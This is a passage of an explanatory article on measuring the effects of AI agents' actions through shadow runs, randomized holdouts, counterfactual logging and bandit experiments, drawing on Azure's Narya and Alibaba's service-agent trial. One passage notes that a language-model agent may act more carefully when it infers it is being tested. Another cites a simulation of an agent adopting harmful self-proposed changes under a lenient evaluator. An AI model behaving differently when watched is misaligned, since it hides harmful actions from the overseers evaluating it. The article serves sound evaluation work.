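The shadow run directly measured how many X-rays would move up the queue. The chosen settings flagged 21.6 percent, compared with 10.8 and 37.9 percent for two alternatives. These figures are valuable to a department deciding how many urgent cases it can handle. The estimate of 79 percent is also fairly safe, since it changes by only about one point if the true cancer rate is anywhere between 0.5 and 2 percent. The share of flagged X-rays that show cancer is much less certain. Bramley and colleagues estimate 4.4 percent,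 but over the same range of cancer rates it would vary from about 2 to 9 percent.

The 96 percent figure doesn't show how the software performs on tumors that radiologists overlooked, because the team left out patients whose original X-ray report described no abnormality. The paper's authors include employees of the software's maker and of the company whose platform ran it.

The trial also provides no evidence that anyone would have received a diagnosis sooner, because no X-ray moved up the queue. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same distinction for software that examines tissue samples. A silent deployment can test the software's reliability, speed and accuracy on incoming cases, but cannot directly establish that pathologists would have less work or report sooner.

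Other hospital teams have run their shadow lanes for longer. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent evaluations of models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. The operator of a server agent needs enough time to collect the proposals, plus one full outcome window after the last one. If that window is at least 10 days, as Narya's is, a one-week shadow run is useful only for technical checks.

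A shorter run can measure an earlier sign instead of the final outcome, such as memory errors in the next hour instead of an outage in the next month. Joshi and colleagues suggest doing this if the earlier sign correlates with the outcome that matters. But a correlation that holds for servers people leave alone may not hold for restarted ones, because a restart could clear the memory errors without preventing the later outage.

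### Scores in place of outcomes

An operator who can't wait for outcomes, or can't observe them, may ask a person or another AI model to score the proposals. A grader can give an opinion on a restart that never happened, but that opinion doesn't supply the missing Y(1). If the grader is too generous, collecting more scores won't correct the bias.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated this failure for changes that an agent proposes to its own setup, such as its instructions or tools. The same arithmetic applies to scoring restarts. Each simulated campaign had ten candidate changes, each equally likely to be harmful (a true effect of −0.10) or beneficial (+0.25). The simplest rule adopted a change if its measured improvement was at least 0.05 after allowing for sampling error.

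When the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25 on average, a harmful change with a true effect of −0.10 appeared to have an effect of +0.15, well above the threshold for adoption. The rule adopted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the rule failed in practically every campaign where it could. The result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 observations per candidate, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the evaluator's bias.

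The rule adopted no harmful changes when the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.10 or not at all. With these effects and this bar, it starts adopting them once the overstatement exceeds about 0.15. Lonkar chose all these numbers and tested no real agent, so the simulation shows how the failure works but not how often it happens.

The paper's remedy is to compare the evaluator with a more trusted procedure on a separate sample and subtract a cautious estimate of how much the evaluator overstates. In the same conditions, this rule adopted no harmful changes, but it was slower to accept good ones. With 5,000 observations per sample, it accepted between 53 and 76 percent of them. The remedy depends on the separate sample being representative. In a further test where every candidate was harmful, the evaluator overstated by 0.25 in the real evaluation but by only 0.05 in the separate sample,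 and the corrected rule adopted a harmful change in all 3,000 campaigns.

This last result is a problem for shadow runs. The most trustworthy check on a grader's opinion of a restart is what happened afterward. In a shadow run, we can see that outcome only when an engineer also chose to restart, and these are probably the clearest cases. A grader that is accurate on them may still be far too generous on the proposals that the engineer rejected.

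### After the first step

Many agents carry out tasks in several steps, and in a shadow lane only the first proposed step is fully realistic. For example, an agent might move customers off a server before restarting it, then check the server and move them back. In a shadow lane the gateway stops the first move but still has to return a reply. If it replies that the move did not happen, the agent may try again or give up. If it replies that the move succeeded, the agent's next reading will show the customers still on the old server. Either way, the agent's second proposal responds to a situation that would not have arisen in the live lane.

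The operator can instead wait until the engineer has taken a step, show the agent the new state and ask what it would do next. Each proposal then responds to a real situation, but the engineer's earlier steps created that situation, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The agent's success rate on whole tasks can be much lower than its success rate on single steps. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten steps of a task right only about 60 percent of the time. To measure the later steps properly, the operator has to execute some of the agent's proposals, for instance by randomizing whether to execute the proposal at each step.

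People outside the system don't react to a shadow run either. Suppose an agent proposes refunds and the operator only logs them, so the customers never find out. In the live lane, some customers would tell others that refunds had become easy to get, and the next month there would be more claims, perhaps less honest ones. The shadow log includes only the claims people make under the old policy.

Staff, on the other hand, may react too much. If engineers can read the proposals and act on the good ones, the 130 outages might fall to 60, and the agent would appear less useful because people were already using its advice. Engineers might also relax, assuming the agent is monitoring, which would make the ceiling too high. Kwong and colleagues avoided both problems by having a separate research team record the predictions out of the clinicians' sight. GitHub's staged mode shows its previews to users,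 which helps them review an agent but can change the baseline.

Hiding a warning is uncomfortable when the danger is serious. An operator can decide in advance which proposals staff must see, and then analyze those cases separately.

Finally, an agent built on a language model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Implausible replies from the gateway, or a server with "test" in its name, could reveal the shadow lane. If the agent then becomes more careful, the shadow log will omit some of the harmful actions it would take in the live lane. Using the same gateway and credentials in both lanes removes some of the clues. The operator can also send copies of the same inputs through both lanes and compare the agent's first proposals. If these differ by more than the agent's ordinary variation from run to run, the agent is probably responding to the lane. A holdout lane avoids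 this problem for the first proposal, because the agent makes that proposal before the random draw.

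## How does a randomized holdout measure the effect of executing?

The shadow run of 1,000 restart proposals measured the outage rate without restarts, 13 percent, but not the rate with them. A randomized holdout measures both, because it randomly selects which proposals to execute and which to withhold.

### The proposal comes before the draw

The gateway first logs the agent's proposal, as in a shadow run. A random draw then determines whether the gateway executes or withholds the restart. The gateway also logs the result of the draw and the *assignment probability*, which is the chance that the draw would send the proposal to the lane it did.

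Running the agent in both lanes lets the operator see which servers it would have restarted in the holdout lane, provided the agent can't tell which lane it is in. If it could tell, it might propose different restarts in each. If the operator made the draw first and ran the agent only on servers in the live lane, the operator would have to compare all the servers in one lane with all the servers in the other, and most would be healthy machines that the agent would never have touched.

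Any other step that can block a restart should also come before the draw. Suppose a safety rule forbids restarting database servers, but the gateway checks the rule only just before executing a restart. The rule then removes database servers from the live lane but not from the holdout lane, so the lanes are no longer comparable.

The outcome window opens at the decision in both lanes. Suppose restarts wait an hour in a queue, and ten of the 1,000 servers in the live lane fail during that hour. If the live lane's window opened at the restart instead, those ten failures would go uncounted, and the restarts would seem to prevent about one more outage per hundred servers than they really do.

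### Each server keeps its lane

The agent may soon repeat a withheld proposal, just as it may in a shadow lane. If the gateway withheld 10 percent of proposals and made a new draw each time, only one server in a thousand would go through three proposals without a restart, so almost every server in the holdout lane would end up being restarted anyway.

The operator therefore assigns each server to a lane once and keeps it there until the experiment ends. A common method is to hash the server's ID together with the experiment's name, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The gateway withholds the restart if the number is below 0.1. Levy and colleagues assign Azure's servers this way because a server's condition at one warning may be closely related to its condition at the next. The hash fixes the lane in advance, but this does no harm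 if the gateway looks up the lane only after logging the proposal and the agent never sees it.

For refunds, the operator should randomly assign customers rather than tickets, because a customer who gets no refund may open a second ticket. This works only if each customer's ID stays the same. Websites often recognize visitors by a browser cookie, and *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) points out that someone who deletes the cookie or switches devices looks like a new user. The same person can then end up in both groups, which tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. The same problem can occur when a customer has two accounts, or when a server gets a new ID because engineers rebuilt it.

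The share of proposals withheld should also stay constant. Suppose restarts have no effect, and the operator withholds 10 percent of 1,000 proposals in a quiet week and 50 percent of 1,000 in a bad week.

| Week | Outage rate in both lanes | Outages among executed | Outages among withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 |
| Bad | 20% | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Both together | | 145 of 1,400 (10.4%) | 105 of 600 (17.5%) |

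In the combined figures, restarts appear to prevent seven outages per hundred, but only because more of the withheld proposals came from the bad week. Combining the weeks repeats the mistake in the kidney stone comparison, which combined stone sizes. Comparing the lanes within each week and then averaging the differences avoids this.

### The estimate and its interval

Suppose the experiment ends with 1,000 servers in each lane. Of the 1,000 that the agent restarted, 900 had no outage. Of the 1,000 whose restart the gateway withheld, 870 had none. The estimated average effect is 0.10 − 0.13 = −0.03, or three fewer outages per hundred proposals. Its standard error is

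√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0143.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the restarts prevented between 0.2 and 5.8 outages per hundred, net of any they caused.

The restarts produced about 30 additional days without an outage. Of the 1,000 restarts, 900 were followed by a day without an outage, but about 870 such days would have happened anyway. The operator could truthfully report a "90% success rate", but reporting it would give the agent credit for all 900.

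Preventing 30 outages may not be enough to justify 1,000 restarts. With the interruption times from the shadow run example, 1,000 restarts must prevent 100 outages to be worthwhile, and even the upper end of the interval is only 58. By that measure, the operator should switch the agent off.

Kohavi and Longbotham recommend agreeing in advance on one overall measure that takes such trade-offs into account. In one experiment they describe, adding links inside advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing raised revenue but slowed the page and worsened measures of user engagement. When Bing showed fewer ads per search to make room, the links still added tens of millions of dollars a year and users were no worse off. For the server agent, total minutes of interruption would be a better measure than the number of outages.

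The interval also assumes that each lane contains 1,000 different servers. If the 1,000 proposals in each lane came from only 200 servers, five from each, and a server's five proposals always ended the same way, the interval would be √5 times as wide, from about −3.2 to 9.2 outages prevented per hundred. Analysts can satisfy the assumption by counting only the first proposal from each server. To keep repeat proposals, they need a method that allows for them, such as a bootstrap that resamples whole servers to see how much the estimate varies.

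Before trusting any of these figures, the operator should check that the lanes are the right size. If 2,000 servers were meant to be split evenly, a split of 1,100 to 900 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. A fault is much more likely, such as servers that crash before sending their logs and so disappear from the holdout lane. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend hiding the results if an imbalance has a probability below about one in a thousand. They also recommend regular A/A tests, in which both groups get identical treatment and any difference is due to chance or a fault. An operator can do this with little extra work during a shadow run by assigning servers to lanes while withholding every restart.

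### Who was helped and who was harmed

The average effect is a net figure, so the holdout can't show how many servers the restarts saved and how many they harmed, but it does set limits on both numbers.

The 100 outages per 1,000 servers in the live lane come from servers that fail either way and servers that fail only if restarted. The 130 in the holdout lane come from servers that fail either way and servers that fail only if left alone. The number that fail either way is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 100, and it determines the other two numbers.

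| Fail either way | Outages caused by restarts | Outages prevented | Survive either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 870 |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 820 |
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 770 |

All three rows fit the data equally well, as does every case in between. In each case, the number of prevented outages is 30 higher than the number caused. A longer experiment would make the totals of 100 and 130 more precise, but wouldn't help us choose between the rows.

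Which row is true affects what to do next. If the top row is true, restarts cause no outages on these servers, so they can't be made any safer. If the bottom row is true, an agent that knew which servers to leave alone could prevent 130 outages instead of a net 30.

Dividing the servers by something recorded before the draw can narrow the range. Suppose half the servers in each lane are new and half are old. Of the new servers, 10 of 500 fail after a restart and 100 of 500 fail without one. Of the old servers, 90 of 500 fail after a restart and 30 of 500 fail without one. The totals are still 100 and 130, but restarts must have caused at least 60 of the outages among the old servers, perhaps because old machines often don't come back up. The operator can then choose to restart only the new servers.

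The operator should choose such groups before looking at the results. Someone who tries 50 ways of dividing the servers will probably find a few that show a difference by chance.

### How many proposals it takes

To plan a holdout, the operator decides what effect would be worth detecting and how often the experiment should detect it. With equal lanes, the number of proposals needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

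where p₁ is the expected outage rate with a restart and p₀ the rate without. The 1.96 is for a 95 percent interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance that the interval excludes zero if the effect is real, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For rates of 10 and 13 percent, n is about 1,770.

The experiment with 1,000 proposals per lane was therefore too small. It had only about a 56 percent chance of detecting a true effect of three points, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero. With lanes of that size, an estimate must be about 2.8 points or more to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were two points, every significant result would exaggerate it. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve. This is a good reason to repeat an experiment with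 such a marginal result.

An even split gives the most precise estimate for a given number of proposals, but it withholds half of them. If the operator withholds a share w instead, the total needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/(1 − w) + p₀(1 − p₀)/w] / (p₀ − p₁)².

| Share withheld | Proposals needed in all | Proposals withheld | Extra outages from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,540 | 1,770 | 53 |
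| 10% | 10,700 | 1,070 | 32 |
| 1% | 99,300 | 990 | 30 |

The last column assumes that restarts prevent three outages per hundred. Lowering the holdout from 50 to 10 percent avoids 21 outages but extends the test from 35 days to 107 for an agent that makes 100 proposals a day. Lowering it further to 1 percent would avoid only two more outages and take almost three years, so a holdout of about 10 percent is a sensible compromise for this agent.

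An operator who doesn't yet trust the agent can do the reverse and execute only 10 percent of the proposals. This takes about 8,900 proposals, of which the agent executes about 890.

Smaller effects take more proposals to detect. To detect a fall in outages from 13 to 12 percent, the operator would need about 17,100 proposals per lane, almost ten times as many as for a fall to 10 percent. Adjusting for information from before the draw can reduce the number. If the agent's predicted risk of failure has a correlation of 0.5 with later outages, adjusting for it reduces the variance of the estimate by 25 percent (the square of the correlation), so the experiment needs about a quarter fewer proposals.

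The operator should also decide the length of the experiment in advance. An analyst who checks the results every day and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will get false alarms far more than 5 percent of the time, unless they use a method designed for repeated checks.

### Ghost ads

Some experiments have to assign people before anyone knows whether the action will apply to them. For example, an online advertising platform may randomly divide its users into a group that can see a shoe company's ad and a control group that can't. But only a few people in the first group will see the ad, sometimes 3 percent or less, because it has to win an automated auction for space on a page. Nobody knows which people in the control group would have seen it.

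An older solution was to show the control group a charity's ad and compare the people who saw each ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this no longer works. Modern platforms show each ad to the people most likely to respond, so a shoe company's ad goes to people who like shoes and the charity's ad goes to people who like charities. The charity's ad is also an artificial baseline, because a competitor might have taken the space if the shoe company had not advertised.

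With ghost ads, the platform runs a second, simulated auction that includes the shoe ad for each user in the control group. Whenever the shoe ad wins the simulated auction, the platform logs a "ghost ad" and shows the user the ad that won the real auction. The analyst compares people who saw the shoe ad with control users who have a logged ghost ad.

Johnson and colleagues had to modify this for Google's network, because a website can refuse an ad that has won the auction. Refusals remove people from the treatment group but not from the control group, since nobody offers the website a ghost ad. The platform therefore runs the simulated auction for both groups and compares the users it predicts would see the ad. In a test with a sporting goods retailer, the platform predicted that 566,377 users would see the ad, of whom 70.06 percent were in the treatment group, against a planned 70 percent.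 The ads increased purchases by 12 percent. Comparing all eligible users would have produced estimates with 6 to 16 times the variance, depending on the outcome. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017), a later paper by the same team, uses 432 experiments on Google's network, averaging 4 million users each.

Only the first logged ad is comparable between the groups. In the retailer's campaign, people who bought something saw no more ads, so the ads changed who would see the next one. Restarts likewise change what an agent proposes later. A restarted server may raise no further alarms while one whose restart was withheld raises several, so an analyst who compared all the proposals in both lanes would be comparing different kinds of problems.

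### Comparing only the cases that could differ

*Counterfactual logging* is the equivalent of ghost ads for an AI agent. The operator runs the agent on every case in both lanes and records what it would do, but executes its actions only in the live lane. The analyst then compares the lanes using only the cases where the agent proposed an action. Kohavi and Longbotham call this triggered analysis and recommend it whenever a change can affect only some users. At Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, only about 34 percent of the customers assigned to an experiment on review summaries saw one. A three-point effect on those customers would average only about one point across everyone assigned.

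If the agent would act on 5 percent of cases, comparing all cases requires roughly 20 times as many cases as comparing only those where it would act. Finding 1,770 proposals per lane means running the agent on about 35,400 cases per lane. Averaged over all cases, the three-point effect shrinks to 0.15 points. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the operator would need 400 times 1,770 cases per lane, or about 708,000, which is 20 times 35,400. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule of thumb.

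The factor of 20 assumes that outcomes vary as much in the other 95 percent of cases as in the 5 percent. The factor may be smaller for servers. If only 1 percent of the servers without a proposal have an outage, they add little noise, and comparing the whole fleet takes about three times as many cases as triggered analysis. The gain from triggered analysis is largest when outcomes vary widely among the cases that the agent ignores, as with sales to customers who never contact support.

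The analyst estimates the effect on the whole fleet by multiplying the effect among the proposals by the share of servers that had a proposal. This works for simple counts, but Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, show that a similar shortcut fails for averages of averages. In their example, one user saves 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions, and another saves 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The average saving per session is 50 milliseconds for the first user and 2 for the second, so the mean is 26. Multiplying the average saving in affected sessions, 60 milliseconds, by the average share of affected sessions, 30 percent, gives 18 milliseconds.

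Deng and Hu also suggest checking the cases the analysis leaves out. Servers with no proposal should have the same outage rate in both lanes. If they don't, the log may be missing proposals, or restarting one server may be affecting others.

When the baseline is an older automatic rule, only the cases where the agent and the rule choose differently can show which is better. Finding those cases requires running both on every case, which can take a lot of resources. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* proposes checking only a sample, and reports that in simulations the bias approached zero when the sample was 0.1 percent of observations or less.

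An operator who didn't run the agent in the holdout lane can still recover some of the precision. Deng and colleagues take the treatment cases that the change never reached and give more weight to control cases that resemble them. Since the change affected neither set, any remaining difference between them should be due to chance, and subtracting a suitable multiple of it from the main estimate makes that estimate more precise. In one real experiment, this reduced the variance by a factor of 60. The method depends on finding control cases that are similar to the unaffected treatment cases, and the analyst can only partly test that similarity.

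Limited resources make the comparison harder. If engineers allow only 50 restarts a day, whether a server gets one depends on how it ranks against the others. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) studies trials that compare several rules for allocating a scarce resource, such as visits by a health worker. Combining everyone who got no visit under any of the rules biases the comparison, because each rule leaves out a different kind of person. The paper's method finds people who could have swapped groups without changing anyone's allocation, and averages over all such swaps. This reduced the error by up to about 70 percent.

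### When staff override the draw

Suppose engineers can see the queue of restarts in the live lane and cancel 200 of the 1,000 because the servers look healthy. Four of those 200 servers have an outage, and so do 96 of the 800 that the agent restarts. The holdout lane has 130 outages in 1,000, as before.

| Comparison | Outages with restart | Outages without | Apparent effect per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
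| By assigned lane | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 130 of 1,000 (13.0%) | −3.0 |
| Leaving out the canceled restarts | 96 of 800 (12.0%) | 130 of 1,000 (13.0%) | −1.0 |
| Counting canceled restarts as withheld | 96 of 800 (12.0%) | 134 of 1,200 (11.2%) | +0.8 |

Only the top row is a fair comparison. The other rows exclude healthy servers from the live lane but keep similar ones in the holdout lane, which in the bottom row makes a useful agent look harmful. An *intention-to-treat comparison* groups cases by the lane they were assigned to, regardless of what was done with them afterward. Levy and colleagues likewise count a server under the action their system assigned, even if another action overrode it.

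The three-point estimate is the effect of sending proposals to the live lane, where engineers can cancel them. To estimate the effect of the restarts themselves, the analyst divides that estimate by the difference between the two lanes' shares of servers restarted. Here the share is 80 percent in the live lane and zero among the withheld servers, so the estimated effect is 3 / 0.80 = 3.75 fewer outages per hundred, with an interval of about 0.3 to 7.2. If engineers had also restarted 5 percent of the withheld servers against instructions, the divisor would be 0.75.

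This calculation assumes that the lane affects outages only through restarts, which would be false if engineers watched the withheld servers more closely. If some servers in the holdout lane get restarts, the analyst also has to assume that no server gets one only because it is in that lane. If the chosen baseline is "an engineer handles the case", an engineer's restart of a withheld server is part of the baseline rather than an override, so it needs no correction.

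The operator can avoid most of this by letting engineers cancel proposals before the draw, so that their judgment applies equally to both lanes. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of restarting servers that engineers ruled out. An operator who plans to remove the engineers' veto needs a new holdout that includes those servers.

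## What have holdouts of automated actions found?

Narya, the Azure system that acts on predicted server failures, has run experiments much like the restart example. When it predicted that a server would fail, it randomly assigned the server to one of several responses. In some experiments, one response was NoOp, which means doing nothing. This let Levy and colleagues see what happened to servers that Narya predicted would fail but left alone.

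### How Narya's experiments worked

Each experiment covered servers with one kind of warning, such as repeated processor errors. The warnings came from 51 handwritten rules and a machine learning model. Narya divided the servers evenly among the responses being tested. A typical response blocked new VMs from the server, moved the running VMs to another machine without shutting them down (*live migration*), and sent the server for repair.

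The team counted VM interruptions during the observation window, including those on the machines that received the moved VMs. Otherwise, a response could have looked successful when it had only moved customers from one bad machine to another. They didn't count the cost of idle machines, although they limited how many servers Narya could block at once.

When one response had significantly fewer interruptions than the others, the team applied it to every server with that warning. Reaching that point took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5. Two experiments ended without a clear winner, and three were still running when the paper came out. Levy and colleagues write that the lack of a winner usually means the responses do not differ significantly, but an experiment with too few servers to detect a difference would also end without a winner.

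The reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Stopping an experiment as soon as the difference is significant favors lucky results, and the paper describes an ordinary t-test with no allowance for repeated checks. All but one author also worked for Microsoft. However, they published several results that contradicted their expectations, and these are the most informative part of the paper.

### An accurate warning that came too late

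One experiment tested responses to a disk-controller error, which usually means that the disk is failing. Among past servers with this error and no other warning, 85 percent had failed within seven days, most of them within a few hours. On 25 July 2019, the team began comparing NoOp with a response that blocked new VMs, migrated the running ones and sent the server for repair. They expected the response to have a large benefit because the error was such an accurate warning.

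For months there was no clear difference. Narya could migrate few of the VMs, because the server failed too quickly or the disk was already too damaged. The 85 percent was an upper limit on the benefit, like the outage rate in a shadow run, and migration could not prevent most of those failures.

The team ended the experiment on 12 December, after 140 days, with about 28 percent fewer interruptions than under NoOp. Most of the reduction came from blocking new VMs. Customers shut down their short-lived VMs as usual and no new ones replaced them, so fewer VMs were on the server when it failed. Blocking also kept new customers off servers that would have failed repeatedly.

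The experiment compared the whole response with doing nothing, so it can't show how much blocking alone would have achieved. Measuring that would require a third group of servers that Narya blocked but did not migrate or send for repair. The answer would be useful because blocking is simpler than migration and doesn't interrupt running VMs.

### A fix that never ran and a rule that did harm

In January 2020, the team tried a different response to the same error, a *soft reboot*, which reloads the server's operating system while preserving its VMs. A few offline tests had gone well, but in production Narya attempted it on 51 servers and every attempt failed because the servers did not pass the required preliminary checks. The servers assigned to this response had slightly more interruptions than the others, though the difference was not significant.

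By the intention-to-treat principle, this is a fair estimate of what happens when Azure assigns soft reboots to such servers. It is not evidence about the effect of a successful soft reboot, because none succeeded. A shadow run would have logged 51 reasonable proposals, but unless it also ran the preliminary checks, it would not have shown that Azure could not carry them out.

Another experiment found that part of the old policy was harmful. For a type of cache error that can come from faulty hardware or a temporary fault, the old rule was to wait, then force out the remaining VMs and send the server for repair. The alternative instead returned the server to normal use. The experiment began on 10 March 2020 and reached significance in 15 days.

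During the experiment, interruptions from this type of failure were 25.2 percent lower than under the old policy. After Azure switched every server to the new response, they were 50.3 percent lower. The doubling makes sense if only half the servers got the new response during the experiment. On these figures, about half of the interruptions that Azure attributed to this error came from the forced moves and repairs that were the old rule's last steps. The 50.3 percent figure is less certain because no servers were still getting the old response for comparison.

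### When the better option changed

The third case began on 11 January 2020 and concerned a warning about input/output timeouts, which occur when a disk or other device takes too long to respond. The team compared NoOp with blocking the server, migrating its VMs and later returning it to use. At first NoOp looked better, though not significantly. In late March, the servers that Narya acted on began to do consistently better.

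Levy and colleagues attribute this to an unidentified change in Azure, which is plausible because the system gets frequent software and hardware updates. The early results could also be due to chance, because NoOp's lead was never statistically significant. Either way, a team that had stopped the experiment in February and left these servers alone afterward would have been using the worse option in April.

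### Adjusting the odds during the experiment

An experiment with equal groups gives half the servers the worse response until it ends. To reduce that share, the team switched some experiments to a *bandit*, an algorithm that gradually assigns more cases to whichever option is doing better. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles choosing between machines with unknown payouts.

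Narya uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each response, it keeps a probability distribution for the average number of interruptions per server. The distribution is

Gamma(1 + Σ wᵢcᵢ, 1 + Σ wᵢ),

where cᵢ is the number of interruptions on server i and wᵢ is a weight that shrinks as the observation ages, to almost nothing after three months. For each new server, the algorithm draws one value at random from each response's distribution and chooses the response with the lowest value. The chance of choosing a response is therefore equal to the estimated probability that it is the best one.

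Suppose 40 servers that Narya left alone had 60 interruptions, and 40 others that it acted on had 48. If we ignore the weights, Narya has about an 87 percent chance of acting on the next server. If the averages stay the same until there are 160 servers in each group, the chance rises to about 99 percent. In simulations based on production data, the bandit settled on the best response in about 12 days, compared with 31 for an experiment with equal groups.

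The speed brings a risk of settling on the wrong response, because the formula treats each interruption as a separate event. A single crash can interrupt every VM on a server, so the odds can shift further than the evidence justifies. On 25 April 2020, a chain of failures caused 106 interruptions on one server in the NoOp group of the timeout experiment. In a group of 200 servers, those interruptions alone would raise the average by about half an interruption per server.

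The team therefore set a minimum probability for each response, so that the bandit never stops trying any of them. They found that exploring in 5 to 10 percent of cases worked best, with the higher share for warnings that flag fewer than 100 servers a day. In a simulation of the disk-controller experiment without these safeguards, the bandit settled on one response in 27 percent of runs, and in 19 percent of those it chose the soft reboot, the worst option. For the timeout warning, the minimum kept some servers in each group, so the bandit could detect that acting had become the better choice.

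Slow outcomes are another difficulty. Narya waits for the full observation window before it uses a result, so the bandit works with old information. Crediting each day's interruptions to the actions completed that day was faster, but it reduced interruptions by only 7.1 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for waiting.

A bandit also makes the analysis harder because the share of servers withheld changes over time. This can bias a simple comparison, as in the example of the quiet and bad weeks. Narya logs the probability of each choice, which lets analysts correct for this bias. Levy and colleagues still consider experiments with fixed groups safer, and note that such experiments allow more than one measure of cost.

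### What the 26 percent covers

Narya's main result, 26.2 percent fewer interruptions than under the old fixed policy, comes from nine experiments in March 2020. Using the best tested response to every warning from the start would have reduced interruptions by 35.4 percent. Both percentages cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets, so the reduction in all VM interruptions on Azure would be smaller.

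The old policy did harm in the cache case, so part of the 26 percent may come from ending harmful actions rather than preventing failures. To calculate the gain over inaction, the team would have needed a NoOp group in all nine experiments.

Using an old policy as the baseline also exaggerates the savings more as that policy goes out of date. The monthly savings were mostly between 20 and 40 percent, but they jumped in July 2020. A firmware update had caused one rule to flag many healthy servers, and the old policy would have handled those badly. The team corrected the figure downward because they would probably have fixed the old policy if they had still been using it.

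Azure's later system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection (AFPD), adds *contextual bandits*, which use the features of each case and can learn that different servers need different responses. When AFPD can't migrate a customer's VM, it asks the customer to move it, so the outcome also depends on what customers do. Microsoft's claim of "over 36%" fewer reboots comes from Ozturk and colleagues, who describe no control group and give no margin of error.

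Independent tests don't always confirm such claims. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per patient visit from its note-taking software DAX, while a randomized trial found no significant effect on the time doctors spent on notes. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the example is a good reason to treat the 36 percent as unconfirmed.

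### A service agent compared with people

Narya's experiments compared automated responses with one another or with inaction. Alibaba compared an AI agent with the people who had been doing the job, in an August 2024 experiment on its shopping platform Taobao that involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the experiment. One of the paper's authors works for Alibaba.

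The agent used a large language model to talk to customers and carry out service tasks. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent while it handled standard requests. These workers could take over at any time, and they handled all other requests themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves. In both groups, the platform labeled the chats that were suitable for the agent, which made up 5.8 percent of the total. The analysts could therefore compare the same kind of chat with and without the agent, as in counterfactual logging.

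The agent made these chats about 15.5 percent shorter but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The paper reports a 16.8 percent reduction in length because it treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage change.

The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call the effect on repeat contacts limited because the increase was not statistically significant when they analyzed the data by day. But the interval extends to about 5 points, and the increase was significant when they analyzed the data by hour, so the agent may well have left more problems unsolved than the workers did.

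Chats that the agent never touched also benefited slightly. Workers with an agent finished these chats about 2 percent faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because they switched between conversations less often. Since the untouched chats were 94 percent of the total, the average rating across all chats did not change significantly. Randomizing individual chats instead of workers would have hidden this benefit, because the same workers would have handled the comparison chats.

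### The chats that nobody took over

A takeover is a kind of reversal, so the experiment directly tests what a reversal rate shows. Workers took over 65 percent of the 11,069 chats that the agent started. Monitoring software triggered some takeovers when it detected a technical problem or an upset customer, and workers initiated others themselves. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person handled from start to finish.

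| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Difference in rating | Difference in duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software called in the worker for a technical problem | 44% | −0.01 | 21% longer |
| Software called in the worker for an upset customer | 9% | −0.93 | 50% longer |
| Worker stepped in without a prompt | 12% | −0.52 | 10% longer |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −0.86 | 48% shorter |

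The durations again differ from the paper's because we converted its logarithms into percentages. Weighted by share of chats, the differences in rating average −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomized comparison. About two thirds of that loss comes from the bottom row, so an operator who counted every chat without a takeover as a success would have missed most of it.

These comparisons are weaker than the randomized ones because whether anyone takes over depends on how the chat is going. In the bottom row, the agent's ratings were much lower than the humans', even though this probably favors the agent. The software and the workers had already removed the chats in which they detected trouble, while the matched human chats include some that went badly.

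Repeat contacts were no more common after the chats that nobody took over, so Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's manner rather than its solutions. This explanation fits the data, but only about one in six of these chats and their matches received a rating. Customers who rate a chat may also differ from those who don't.

The agent may still have been a good investment despite the drop in ratings. Its chats took about half as long when nobody intervened, and Alibaba extended it to all workers the day after the experiment ended. Whether that was the right decision depends on how Alibaba values the time saved against the lower ratings. The extension also ended the holdout, so Alibaba could no longer use it to measure whether later versions of the agent closed the gap in ratings.

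### A chatbot compared with no service

A similar use of AI looked much better in an experiment at another online retailer, mainly because the baseline was so different. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, describe seven experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran in 2023 and 2024. One tested a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought anything. Customers in the control group got an automatic message saying customer service was unavailable.

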